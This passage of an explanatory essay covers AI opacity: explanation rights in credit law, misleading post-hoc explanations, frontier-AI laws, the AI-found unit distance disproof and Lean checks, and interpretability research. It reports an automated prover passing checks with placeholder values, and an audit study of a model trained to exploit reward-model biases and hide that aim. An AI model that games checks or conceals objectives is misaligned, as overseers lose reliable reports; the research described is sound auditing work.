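| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Only if the decision counts as automated, perhaps because the officer nearly always follows the summaries | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | Partly: the lender can describe the process, but not how the model chose what to leave out |
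| AI Act, Article 86 | Probably not before December 2, 2027 | The model's role and the main elements of the decision | Yes, if the officer reports her reasons honestly |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Yes, in the United States | The main reasons for the refusal | Yes, because the officer did consider the missed payments |

The lender might argue that summarising a file is only a preparatory task, which can exempt a system from the AI Act's high-risk rules. The exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people, and summarising someone's finances may well count as profiling.

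Under any of these rules, the lender could truthfully say that it refused the loan because of two missed payments. That would help the woman, who could reply that she was in hospital. But it wouldn't tell her that the officer never saw the letter. The kind of answer the CJEU suggested wouldn't tell her either. The lender could correctly say that she would have got the loan if she hadn't missed the payments, but she needs to know whether she would have got it if the officer had read page 38.

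In Europe, she might do better to ask for the summary itself. The GDPR gives people a right to copies of their personal data, whether or not a decision was automated, and the CJEU treated a credit profile as personal data. A summary of her finances almost certainly qualifies too. She could compare it with her file and notice the missing letter within minutes, without knowing how the model works.

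Finding out why the model left the letter out would take longer. The lender could have the model summarise the file 100 times with the letter on page 38 and 100 times with it on page 1. If 20 summaries in the first set and 90 in the second mentioned the letter, its position would clearly matter in this file. The lender still wouldn't know whether the model also tends to ignore medical letters, or letters in general. The lender could ask the model, but models' explanations of their own behaviour are sometimes false.

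A careful lender could make the question less important by writing down its own rule on missed payments, using the model only to find the relevant entries, and asking applicants about anything unfavourable before refusing them. The reasons for a refusal would then come from that rule and a person. This would use up some of the time the model saved.

### Explanations fitted afterwards

Companies often explain an opaque model by training a simpler one to imitate its outputs and then reading the simpler model's rules. Vredenburgh relies partly on such methods to argue that providing explanations needn't be very burdensome.

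In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021), Boris Babic and colleagues object that the simpler model's rules may differ from those of the opaque model. Doctors who read these rules may wrongly believe they understand a recommendation. The explanations can also be unstable, with very similar patients receiving quite different ones. Babic and colleagues would rather regulators insist on good clinical trials.

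A high rate of agreement between the two models can be almost meaningless. If a lender's model refuses 50 of 1,000 applicants, a simple model that approves everybody will agree with it 95 percent of the time and explain none of the refusals.

Closer imitations can mislead too. Suppose the lender's model lowers applicants' scores for living in certain districts, where incomes also happen to be low. A simple model that uses only income could give the same result for nearly every applicant. If the lender relied on the simple model to explain its decisions, it would tell a woman from one of those districts that her income was too low. She might take a second job, apply again and be rejected for the same reason. The explanation would also have hidden what could be unlawful discrimination.

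A company could deliberately make a model's explanations misleading. In *You Shouldn't Trust Me* (2020), Botty Dimanov and colleagues adjusted models so that common explanation methods showed almost no influence from a sensitive characteristic. The models' accuracy barely changed, and they could still be unfair.

Vredenburgh recognises that simplified explanations can give people an illusion of understanding. She would rule out an opaque procedure when the stakes are high, the decision harms people or withholds something they are entitled to, and they had no chance to learn how to meet its rules. In a circular it has since withdrawn, the CFPB similarly warned lenders that they had to be able to check explanations that only approximate a model, and that this might be impossible with less interpretable models.

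### What the laws on frontier developers require

Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and sets a 15-day limit for reporting serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the law will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation reach $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

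These laws deal mainly with catastrophes. SB 53, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. None of the three laws would help the woman with the missing letter, and none requires a developer to explain the mechanism behind its model's behaviour.

A good argument against requiring companies to explain a model's mechanism is that nobody yet knows what explanation to demand. An official can check whether a company published a framework or reported an incident within 72 hours, but would have no reliable way to tell a faithful account of the mechanism from a merely plausible one, which would be easier to write. A law could also tie companies to a method that researchers are about to abandon. The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both changed direction since 2025.

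Developers write their own frameworks, and an auditor can confirm that a company followed its framework without learning whether the framework was any good. Duties to publish and report also give companies little reason to pay for research into how models work internally.

Legislators could discourage opacity without defining the right explanation. The American credit rule requires lenders to give accurate reasons but doesn't specify how they should explain their models. Lenders have to find a way of making decisions that lets them give those reasons. A similar law could stop developers from giving a model certain powers, such as control of a power grid, until they could show that it wouldn't misuse them. This would mean doing without some useful systems, as London warned about medicine. That loss seems justified where one failure could be catastrophic, but not for most everyday uses.

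The EU's July 2026 amendments let the AI Office order companies it supervises to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems", and to keep the data and documents the Office needs. The Office can therefore demand more as research improves, without a new law.

### Liability when no one can show the cause

Someone who sues for negligence usually has to prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. If a patient has a heart attack after the clinic's model mislabels her message, her lawyers have to show that a nurse would have acted on the correct label and that earlier treatment would have helped. They don't need to know why the model mislabeled the message. Carelessness is harder to prove, because they have to show what the clinic or its supplier should have done differently, and the supplier can reply that nobody could have foreseen the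 mistake.

Strict liability removes that defence in many cases by making manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends this to software, including AI, for products put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person normally has to prove the defect and its link to the harm. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, she only has to show that both are likely, and the court must then presume them unless the company proves otherwise. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. But the directive only covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help someone whose only harm was being denied a loan.

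Even these rules may fail when a fault harms a few people among many. Suppose an update to a chatbot raises the number of users who stop taking a necessary medicine from 10 in a million to 15. The update is responsible for five of the 15 cases, but nobody can tell which five. For each person, the probability that the update was the cause is:

(15 − 10) / 15 ≈ 33 percent

Civil courts generally require a probability of more than 50 percent. If these figures were the only evidence, all 15 people would lose, even though the company harmed five of them. The update would have to more than double the rate before any of them could win.

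Courts and governments have sometimes relaxed this requirement. In 2002 Britain's highest court allowed workers with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, to claim from employers who had wrongly exposed them to it, even though nobody could show which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. Since 1988 an American fund has compensated people for certain injuries that appear within a set time after a vaccination, without requiring each person to prove the cause. A tax on vaccines pays for it. AI companies could pay into a similar fund, but its managers would need to know which harms a chatbot tends to cause and how often those harms happen without one. Doctors have collected such evidence about vaccines for decades, but it barely exists for language models.

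## What happens to science when answers arrive without explanations?

Scientists can use correct answers that nobody can explain, but such answers are harder to build on, and scientists may not notice when the answers stop being correct. Sometimes people can't follow the result itself, as with an enormously long proof. In other cases the result is simple, such as "hostile posts rose by 30 percent", but a language model labelled the posts and nobody can explain how it chose the labels.

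### Physics that no physicist can follow

Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, expects computers will probably soon find solutions that physicists can't understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. But he thinks new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. Grace Huckins reported his view in MIT Technology Review on November 30, 2026, according to Newsroom America's summary, *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026).

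Prediction without understanding is already possible. The World Economic Forum's *What does artificial intelligence mean for the future of science?* (2018) describes a program that predicted a chaotic system much further ahead than people had thought possible. The program had learned only from observations of the system and had none of its equations. Someone who just wants a forecast doesn't need the equations. But a physicist who has them can also work out what would happen in conditions nobody has recorded, where there is little reason to trust a program that learned from records.

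Mathematics is a good place to test Krenn's worry, because a mathematical answer normally comes with a proof. People can read the proof even if they can't explain the model that wrote it.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and the corners of a rhombus made of two unit equilateral triangles give five.

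For large n, Erdős used a square grid. If neighbouring points are 1 apart, each point away from the edge has four others at distance 1. But it has eight at distance √5, each reached by going one step along one axis and two along the other. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √5 turns these into unit distances. Using √65 instead gives 16 unit distances per point, and √1105 gives 32. By choosing better distances as the grid grew, Erdős made the number of pairs grow slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, with the number of pairs at most n^(1 + ε), where ε shrinks towards zero as n grows.

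In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved this. The model found a way to construct ever larger sets of n points with at least n^(1 + ε) pairs, where ε is tiny but stays the same as n grows.

Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. He kept this number system and found good distances by multiplying more and more primes (65 is 5 × 13, and 1105 is 5 × 13 × 17). The model's construction instead uses a fixed set of primes and ever larger number systems, in which each of those primes splits into more and more factors. These systems form grids in many dimensions, and projecting part of one onto the plane gives the points.

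Nine mathematicians checked the proof and published a shorter version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The model had used a fairly large number of primes, and one of the nine, Will Sawin, saw that a single prime was enough. They also used a simpler kind of number system. They understood the proof but aren't sure why the model had chosen the more awkward kind, though one line of its chain of thought mentions possible "nuisances" with the simpler one.

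In their worked example, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. For n^ε to reach even 2, n would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, raised ε to 0.014, so n^ε reaches 2 at about 3 × 10²¹ points.

Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, asked whether mathematicians now understand discrete geometry better, and answered "a moderated yes". The disproof shows that number theory is much more relevant to such problems than people suspected. It doesn't introduce powerful new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have required.

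Sawin also identified a related problem where the method has difficulty, which is to find the fewest different distances n points can have. Each additional prime factor of size 101 roughly doubles the relevant count in the unit distance problem, but improves the corresponding count in the related problem by only about 1 percent, too little to offset the disadvantages of the larger number systems.

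This case is evidence against Krenn's fear, but only for proofs of this kind. Victor Wang, also one of the nine, notes that the complete argument takes a few pages for someone with the right background. He thinks people might have been less willing to check the details if it had been longer.

### Knowing that a proof is correct

A chessboard with two opposite corners removed has 62 squares, but 31 dominoes cannot cover them. A computer can show this by trying every arrangement, and if the program is sound, the answer is certain. The explanation is that every domino covers one black and one white square, but opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Someone who sees this also knows, without running the program again, that removing any other two squares of the same colour would make the task impossible.

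Mathematicians can now use computers to verify very advanced proofs. Lean, a program known as a proof assistant, checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Several teams tried to put the unit distance disproof into Lean, and their results show that a successful check confirms only what the program was given to check.

*LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a failed attempt to formalize a proof in Lean. The proof relies on deep number theory, almost none of which was in Lean's main library. The automated system created a dummy record, treated it as a number system and filled in the key step with placeholder values. This passed the checks but proved nothing about actual number systems. Later steps needed properties that the dummy didn't have, so the run stalled before it reached the theorem.

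Other teams got further by assuming two older theorems without proving them. The company Logical Intelligence did this with its *Aleph Prover*, in about 33,000 lines. *Beyond the Library* (2026) needed only 14,831, and includes a check by hand that the two theorems were stated correctly. Then, on June 26, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that he had guided ChatGPT to a complete version that assumes only the axioms of mathematics. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who works on putting this area of number theory into Lean, writes in *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that a year earlier the hardest part had "seemed like a fantasy".

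Alexeev's version leaves no serious doubt that the disproof is correct, but a mathematician who wants to know why the conjecture fails would learn more from the few pages by Alon and colleagues. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* formalises a one-page argument by the mathematician Levent Alpöge. Alpöge's argument uses simpler mathematics but proves less, because it doesn't establish a fixed ε.

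Other researchers were already using the disproof in June. *Furthest Pair Requires Quadratic Time in Superconstant Dimension under SETH* (2026) builds on it to study how long a computer needs to find the two points in a set that are furthest apart.

### The Fields medallists' warning

On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration against the way AI companies use famous problems as benchmarks. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics a week earlier. Terence Tao, one of the signatories, also posted the declaration on his blog. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) explains that the signatories chose not to consult more widely because they thought the matter was urgent.

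*25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, reports that 25 Fields medallists accept that language models can now solve major problems, but see solving problems as only a tool and a proxy for the main goal of conceptual understanding. People usually solved famous problems by finding new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. If companies compete to produce solutions quickly, the number of solved problems can rise without a matching rise in people's understanding. The medallists also worry about students, who develop their abilities by struggling with problems.

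The Fields medallist William Thurston described the goal in similar terms in 1994: "What we are producing is human understanding" (quoted in Collas, 2026).

More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within about a week, but Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and one of the nine who checked the unit distance proof, published an explanation of why he hadn't. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that ideas of what counts as understanding, and even as a proof, have always changed. His examples include the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over thousands of pages and several decades, which no individual can fully absorb. He thinks it may likewise take "a village of mathematicians" to understand what an AI system produces.

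Nguyen is right that mathematicians already accept results that no one person fully understands, such as the classification of finite simple groups. But the people who wrote that proof understood their own parts and could question one another. When an AI produces a proof, no one starts with that understanding, so mathematicians have to develop it afterwards.

Some specialists say that too little effort goes into understanding AI proofs. Um Sang-il, a mathematician at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, complains in 아이뉴스24's *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (2026) that some companies and individuals care only about having solved an open problem and neglect understanding and developing the solution. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, reports Tao's warning that models may produce proofs faster than people can check, explain and absorb them. These are the impressions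 of well-placed people, not measurements of how many AI proofs nobody has yet understood.

### Models as measuring instruments

Researchers also use language models as instruments, for instance to label more texts than people could read. Suppose 5 percent of the posts on a website are hostile. A model catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. It will report that 6.4 percent of posts are hostile:

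0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.064

The company that owns the model then updates it, and the new version wrongly flags 4 percent of harmless posts. The same calculation now gives 8.3 percent. A researcher who didn't know about the update would report that hostility had risen by 30 percent, even though nothing on the website had changed.

Lingjiao Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84 percent in March to 51 percent in June. If a paper identified the model only as "GPT-4", readers could not tell which version produced its results. Companies also withdraw models. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, a programming model that many researchers had relied on, though it kept access open for research after complaints.

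If a second team gets a different result with a newer model, it can't tell whether the first result was wrong or the change of model caused the difference. This problem comes from secrecy and control, not from technical opacity. Researchers can avoid it by using a model whose weights they can download and keep.

Researchers who keep the model's weights still don't know what it measures. They can have people label a random sample of posts, estimate the model's two error rates and correct the total. The original model flags 6.4 percent of all posts, including 90 percent of the hostile ones and 2 percent of the harmless ones, so (0.064 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) gives the true figure of 5 percent. But suppose the model wrongly flags 6 percent of harmless posts written in a certain dialect. It will then flag 10.2 percent of all posts in that dialect, even if only 5 percent are hostile, and the researchers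 may conclude that its speakers are unusually aggressive. They can check for this if they think of it, but because the model is opaque, nobody can give them a list of all the kinds of post for which its error rates differ.

### A model that speaks is not a theory of speech

Linguists disagree about whether a language model can itself count as a scientific theory. In 2023 Steven Piantadosi argued that such models refute Noam Chomsky's approach to language, which holds that children are born with much of what they need to learn a grammar. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, reply that the models learn from far more text than children do. A child hears at most about 10 million tokens a year, so hearing the 300 billion that GPT-3 trained on would take 30,000 years. GPT-3's success therefore doesn't show that a child could learn in the same way.

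Kodner and colleagues also argue that a theory has to explain as well as predict. A model may give "the dogs bark" a higher probability than "the dogs barks", which matches what English speakers prefer, but a linguist can't learn from this what rule the speakers follow. Kodner and colleagues compare learning about human language from a language model to learning how birds fly from an aeroplane.

The comparison with artificial wings is more favorable to language models than it may seem, since people learned a lot about flight by building wings. But engineers could explain how those wings worked, while a linguist who uses an opaque model to explain a speaker must also explain the model.

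An unexplained model can still refute a claim. Suppose a linguist says that nothing could learn a certain grammatical rule from as much language as a child encounters without innate grammar. A model without innate grammar that learns the rule from that much text proves the linguist wrong, even if no one knows how the model works. The models Piantadosi cited learned from more text than that, which makes his argument much weaker.

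### Illusions of understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned in the journal *Nature* in 2024 that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They described three mistakes that scientists might make without noticing:

- They may think they understand something more deeply than they do, because a tool predicts it well.
- They may think they are exploring every hypothesis, when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test.
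- They may think a tool is neutral, when it reflects the views of those who built it and the data it learned from.

Researchers who study hostile posts, for example, might stop asking what makes people hostile, because a model can easily count hostile posts but can't interview the people who write them.

Psychologists have found that people can overestimate how well they understand things. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of things like zips and flush toilets. People gave lower ratings after trying to write down how these things worked. In another study, Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb described made-up natural phenomena. People thought they understood a phenomenon better if they were told that scientists understood it.

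Messeri and Crockett applied such findings to scientists but did not run an experiment on scientists who use AI. Trained researchers may be better than most people at noticing what they can't explain, at least in their own field. The illusion also doesn't require an opaque tool, since many people run statistical tests they couldn't explain. But someone who doubts her understanding of a statistical test can look it up in a textbook, while no textbook explains how a language model arrives at its answers.

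### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AI systems can also add to what people understand. AlphaZero, a system from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find ideas that AlphaZero used and people didn't, and to teach people those ideas.

The researchers searched AlphaZero's activations for patterns associated with plans, or deliberate series of moves. They kept a pattern only if it contained something missing from human games and another program could play better by learning it. They then chose positions that illustrated each pattern. In one, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue their attack on that side of the board. AlphaZero instead moved its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side.

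*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* reports a study with four leading grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They worked on puzzles made from these positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried again. All four improved at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose.

Four grandmasters is a very small sample. If each had been as likely to get worse as to get better, all four would still have improved one time in 16. Some of the improvement could also have come from practice with the puzzles. A player can also learn to choose AlphaZero's moves without fully knowing why they are good. The grandmasters' comments suggested they had grasped some of the ideas, but according to Newsroom America, it is difficult to judge how fully they understood them.

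It isn't clear how to use the method in physics. Science has no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle, which has an answer that a strong program can check. A physicist also has to explain her method to colleagues, while a grandmaster who has developed a feel for a position can just play the move.

### Who has to understand?

In *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), Jun-Yong Park, a mathematician at the University of Sydney, argues that machines may produce more and more proofs, but only trained people have the ability to interpret, test and extend them. That training takes years and depends on teachers who have had it themselves, so a country that loses the ability can't quickly get it back. Park thinks the United States is letting this ability decline. For example, George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics this year.

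The unit distance case supports his idea of understanding. A certificate from Lean would have shown that the conjecture was false, but Sawin could also explain why the method struggles with a related problem. The classification of finite simple groups supports the point about time. By the 2010s many of the specialists who understood the proof were growing old, and several were writing a new version partly so that the knowledge wouldn't die with them.

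Park's evidence about formal checking is weaker. He argues that formal checking depends on human experts, and cites the failure in *LeanMarathon* and the two unproved theorems in Aleph Prover's version. His essay appeared in July 2026, but in June Alexeev had already announced a version with neither problem. People still have to check that a formal statement matches what Erdős meant, but this takes far fewer experts than writing out a century of number theory by hand.

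Models may also become better at explaining their results. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, called the unit distance proof "very 'human'" and quite well written. Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at building theories and asking interesting questions too. Better explanations would help trained people understand more proofs, but someone would still need to know enough to notice a bad one. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to produce a correct one.

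Mathematicians can guard against this by checking proofs in Lean. No program can check a fluent explanation of why a drug works, so a biologist has to rely on experiments and on what she and her colleagues already understand. Park's argument for training people is about mathematicians, but it may be even stronger in biology.

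## How much of a language model's inner workings can researchers read?

Researchers can read many of a language model's parts and trace some of the steps behind some of its answers, but nobody has read a whole model the way mathematicians read the unit distance proof. The networks that researchers have explained almost completely are far smaller and do a single task. Experts disagree about how much they understand of large models. In October 2026, one said that 2 to 4 percent of one model's neurons are not understood, while another said that people understand less than 0.01 percent of what goes on inside the best models.

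### Addition on a clock face

Neel Nanda and colleagues gave one of the most complete explanations of a neural network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Their network was a transformer, like a language model, but had only one layer and roughly 230,000 weights. It did only addition modulo 113, in which counting returns to 0 after 112, so 80 + 50 gives 130 − 113 = 17. The researchers trained it on 30 percent of all possible pairs of numbers, and it eventually got the other pairs right.

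The network had learned to turn numbers into rotations. Imagine a clock hand that moves 360/113 degrees, or about 3.19 degrees, for each unit. For 80 it turns 254.9 degrees, and for 50 it turns 159.3 degrees. Together these make 414.2 degrees, which is one full turn and another 54.2 degrees, exactly where the hand points for 17. The network represents a rotation by the cosine and sine of its angle, and combines two rotations x and y with an identity from school trigonometry (and a matching one for the sine):

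cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the combined rotation. For the right answer, that angle is zero, so it gets the highest possible score, 1.

With this hand alone, 18 would score 0.998, almost as much as 17. The network instead uses five faster hands, which move 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as far for each unit. On the first of these, 18 scores only 0.71. But 25 scores 0.998, because it is eight units from 17 and eight units move that hand almost exactly one full turn. The second of the five hands distinguishes 25 from 17 by giving 25 a score of −0.99. If all five hands counted equally, 25 would score about 1.4 in total and 17 would score 5.

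Nanda and colleagues found these rotations in the weights and activations, then tested the explanation by removing them. Removing any one of the five made the network much worse, while removing other rotations did no harm. The researchers also tracked the rotations through training. The network first memorised its training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, began to get new sums right. The rotations had been growing steadily before that improvement.

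For this network, researchers can explain why it gave a particular answer, what procedure produces all its answers, and how it will handle sums that weren't in its training data. The doctor who wants to know why her clinic's model marked a message as routine would welcome an explanation like that. But Qwen3-32B has about 140,000 times as many weights, and sorting patients' messages has no short formula that researchers could look for inside it. Even for modular addition, an explanation of one network may not apply to another. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that similar networks can learn a different procedure for the same sums.

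### Several meanings in one neuron

The obvious way to start studying a larger network is to look at its neurons one at a time and note what each responds to. Many neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, made this difficult because they seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

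The leading explanation was superposition. A network that needs more features than it has neurons can represent each feature as a pattern across several neurons and let the patterns overlap. Take two neurons and three features, A, B and C, with these patterns:

- A: (1, 0)
- B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- C: (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer detects a feature by multiplying each of the two activations by the feature's number for that neuron and adding the results. If only A is present, the reading for A is 1. The readings for B and C are −0.5, but negative readings are replaced with 0, so the two neurons can represent three features without confusion. But if A and B occur together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for A and B both drop to 0.5, so the arrangement works well only if features rarely occur together. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Toy Models of Superposition*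 (2022) that small networks learn this arrangement when features are rare.

The first neuron is at −0.5 for both B and C, so someone watching only that neuron couldn't tell them apart. If large networks work like this, even a carefully compiled list of what single neurons respond to will be confusing.

### Breaking activations into features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo superposition. It takes a list of activations, x, rewrites it as a combination of features chosen from a much longer list, and rebuilds the activations from those features. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make this quantity small:

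loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

Here x̂ is the rebuilt list, each f is the strength of one feature and can't be negative, and λ is a number the researchers choose. The first part is the reconstruction error. The second part penalizes active features, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild each list from as few of them as it can.

Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 4. An autoencoder with one feature per neuron could rebuild them perfectly with strengths of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. With a feature for the combination (0.6, 0.8), it could rebuild them using that feature alone at a strength of 5, for a penalty of 5λ. A combination that occurs often will therefore tend to get its own feature, and researchers hope that people will recognise what it stands for.

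The penalty also distorts the result. In this example, if λ is 1, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder gives a strength of 4.5 instead of the correct 5. Later designs reduce this distortion.

In 2024 Anthropic found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet this way, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held that feature at a high strength, Claude said that it was the bridge. OpenAI used the same method to find the "toxic persona" in GPT-4o. Adjusting such features can change what a model does, but they leave out a lot of what is in the model's activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a model's activations at a single layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually makes it as bad at predicting text as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Nanda replied that converting the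 drop in performance into computation is hard to do well, and guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway.

### From Dallas to Austin

A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* used attribution graphs to trace these connections, including those involved when Claude adds 36 and 59. The researchers first built a replacement model, in which readable features replace Claude's neurons. For a given prompt, they then calculated how much each feature contributed to each later one, which is roughly its strength multiplied by the weight connecting the two. They removed weak links and grouped similar features until a person could read the graph.

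In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The graph showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and that the word "capital" activated features that prepare the model to name a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features together activated features for saying "Austin". A weaker link ran directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model partly worked out the answer in two steps and partly used an association.

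The researchers tested this by replacing the activations for Texas with those for California, and Claude then answered "Sacramento". An explanation that merely sounded plausible would probably not have predicted this.

*Tracing Thought in Language Models*, an introduction to these methods, calls the resulting view of Claude both partial and extraordinary. Anthropic reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. A person needed a few hours to read one graph, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. In a companion paper, the replacement model gave the same output as the original in only about half of cases, so each graph has to include a correction for whatever the features missed. The method also takes the attention calculation as given, so it can't explain why the model drew on one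 earlier word and not another.

That last gap would matter in the clinic. If the model overlooks chest pain because it draws mostly on a message's opening lines, the fault may lie in the part of the calculation that the graph leaves unexplained. There is also no reason to expect the quarter of prompts with readable graphs to include the ones where something has gone wrong.

### Hunting for a planted fault

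Researchers can test whether such tools are useful by hiding a fault in a model and asking people to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude on invented documents about biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, in the scoring programs that companies use to train chatbots. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases. The model also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents, and it concealed its aim when asked.

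Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had its weights and training data all found the hidden objective. Some of them used sparse autoencoders, as well as searching the data and questioning the model. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model, did not find the objective.

The exercise is good evidence that access helps, but weaker evidence that interpretability does. The successful teams could also search the training data, which contained documents describing the biases the model had learned to exploit. Separating the effect of the interpretability tools from that of the data would require more than four teams, including some with the data but not the tools. The training data also might not describe a fault that nobody planted.

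Later work has tried to find planted faults by examining a model's weights. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of open models before and after further training, including models with emergent misalignment and models that had picked up traits through subliminal learning. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. They also examined methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge about hacking, and most seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Such a finding would justify the effort, because a model that hides knowledge can pass the same test as one that has lost it.

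### A simple rival and a dead salmon

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that it was giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The team had tried using them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts that used tricks unlike those in the training examples. It compared them with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The probe was nearly perfect, while detectors built from the autoencoders' features did worse, especially on unfamiliar tricks.

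This was a fair test of one use of autoencoders, but they seem best suited to another, which is finding features that nobody had asked for, such as the toxic persona. A probe, by contrast, needs labelled examples of whatever it is supposed to detect. Still, the features did worse in the test than a weighted sum of raw activations. One might have expected them to do at least as well if they really were the units in which the model computes.

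*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic doubt. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis, which found parts of the fish's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. The analysis was wrong because it made many comparisons without allowing for chance. If a scan divides a brain into 10,000 small cubes and each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, about 500 will appear to respond even if the brain is dead.

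Méloux and colleagues collect cases in which standard methods, including sparse autoencoders, produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. This can happen even when researchers change a network's internals and observe the effect. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty and test it against specific alternatives. They add that some questions about mechanisms may not have a single answer, because several explanations can fit the same behaviour equally well.

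The criticism affects some results much more than others. Someone who labels a feature "places in Texas" after reading twenty passages may be seeing a pattern that isn't there. It would be much harder to explain away the change from Austin to Sacramento, or the sums modulo 113, where removing a rotation had the predicted effect. But such tests take a lot of work, and nobody has run them on most of the millions of features researchers have labelled.

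### Does a complex system have a short explanation?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think these disappointments come from a mistaken idea of what a language model is. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that models are complex systems with huge numbers of weak connections between their parts. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules, and psychologists don't explain people neuron by neuron. A large model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation short enough to hold in mind would be perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte and a billion times smaller. They reason that if such a short summary could capture what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model.

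Hendrycks and Hiscott add that a summary leaves out exceptions, which are often the dangerous cases. They also list methods that once looked promising. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of its Chinchilla model that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from such work "roughly nonexistent" and would spend less on it.

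Nanda's small network shows that large compressions are sometimes possible. Its weights take up nearly a megabyte, but a few lines of trigonometry describe what it does. That network had only one rule to learn, though. Hendrycks and Hiscott are probably right that a language model can't be compressed that far, because it has absorbed a vast number of facts and exceptions that no formula connects.

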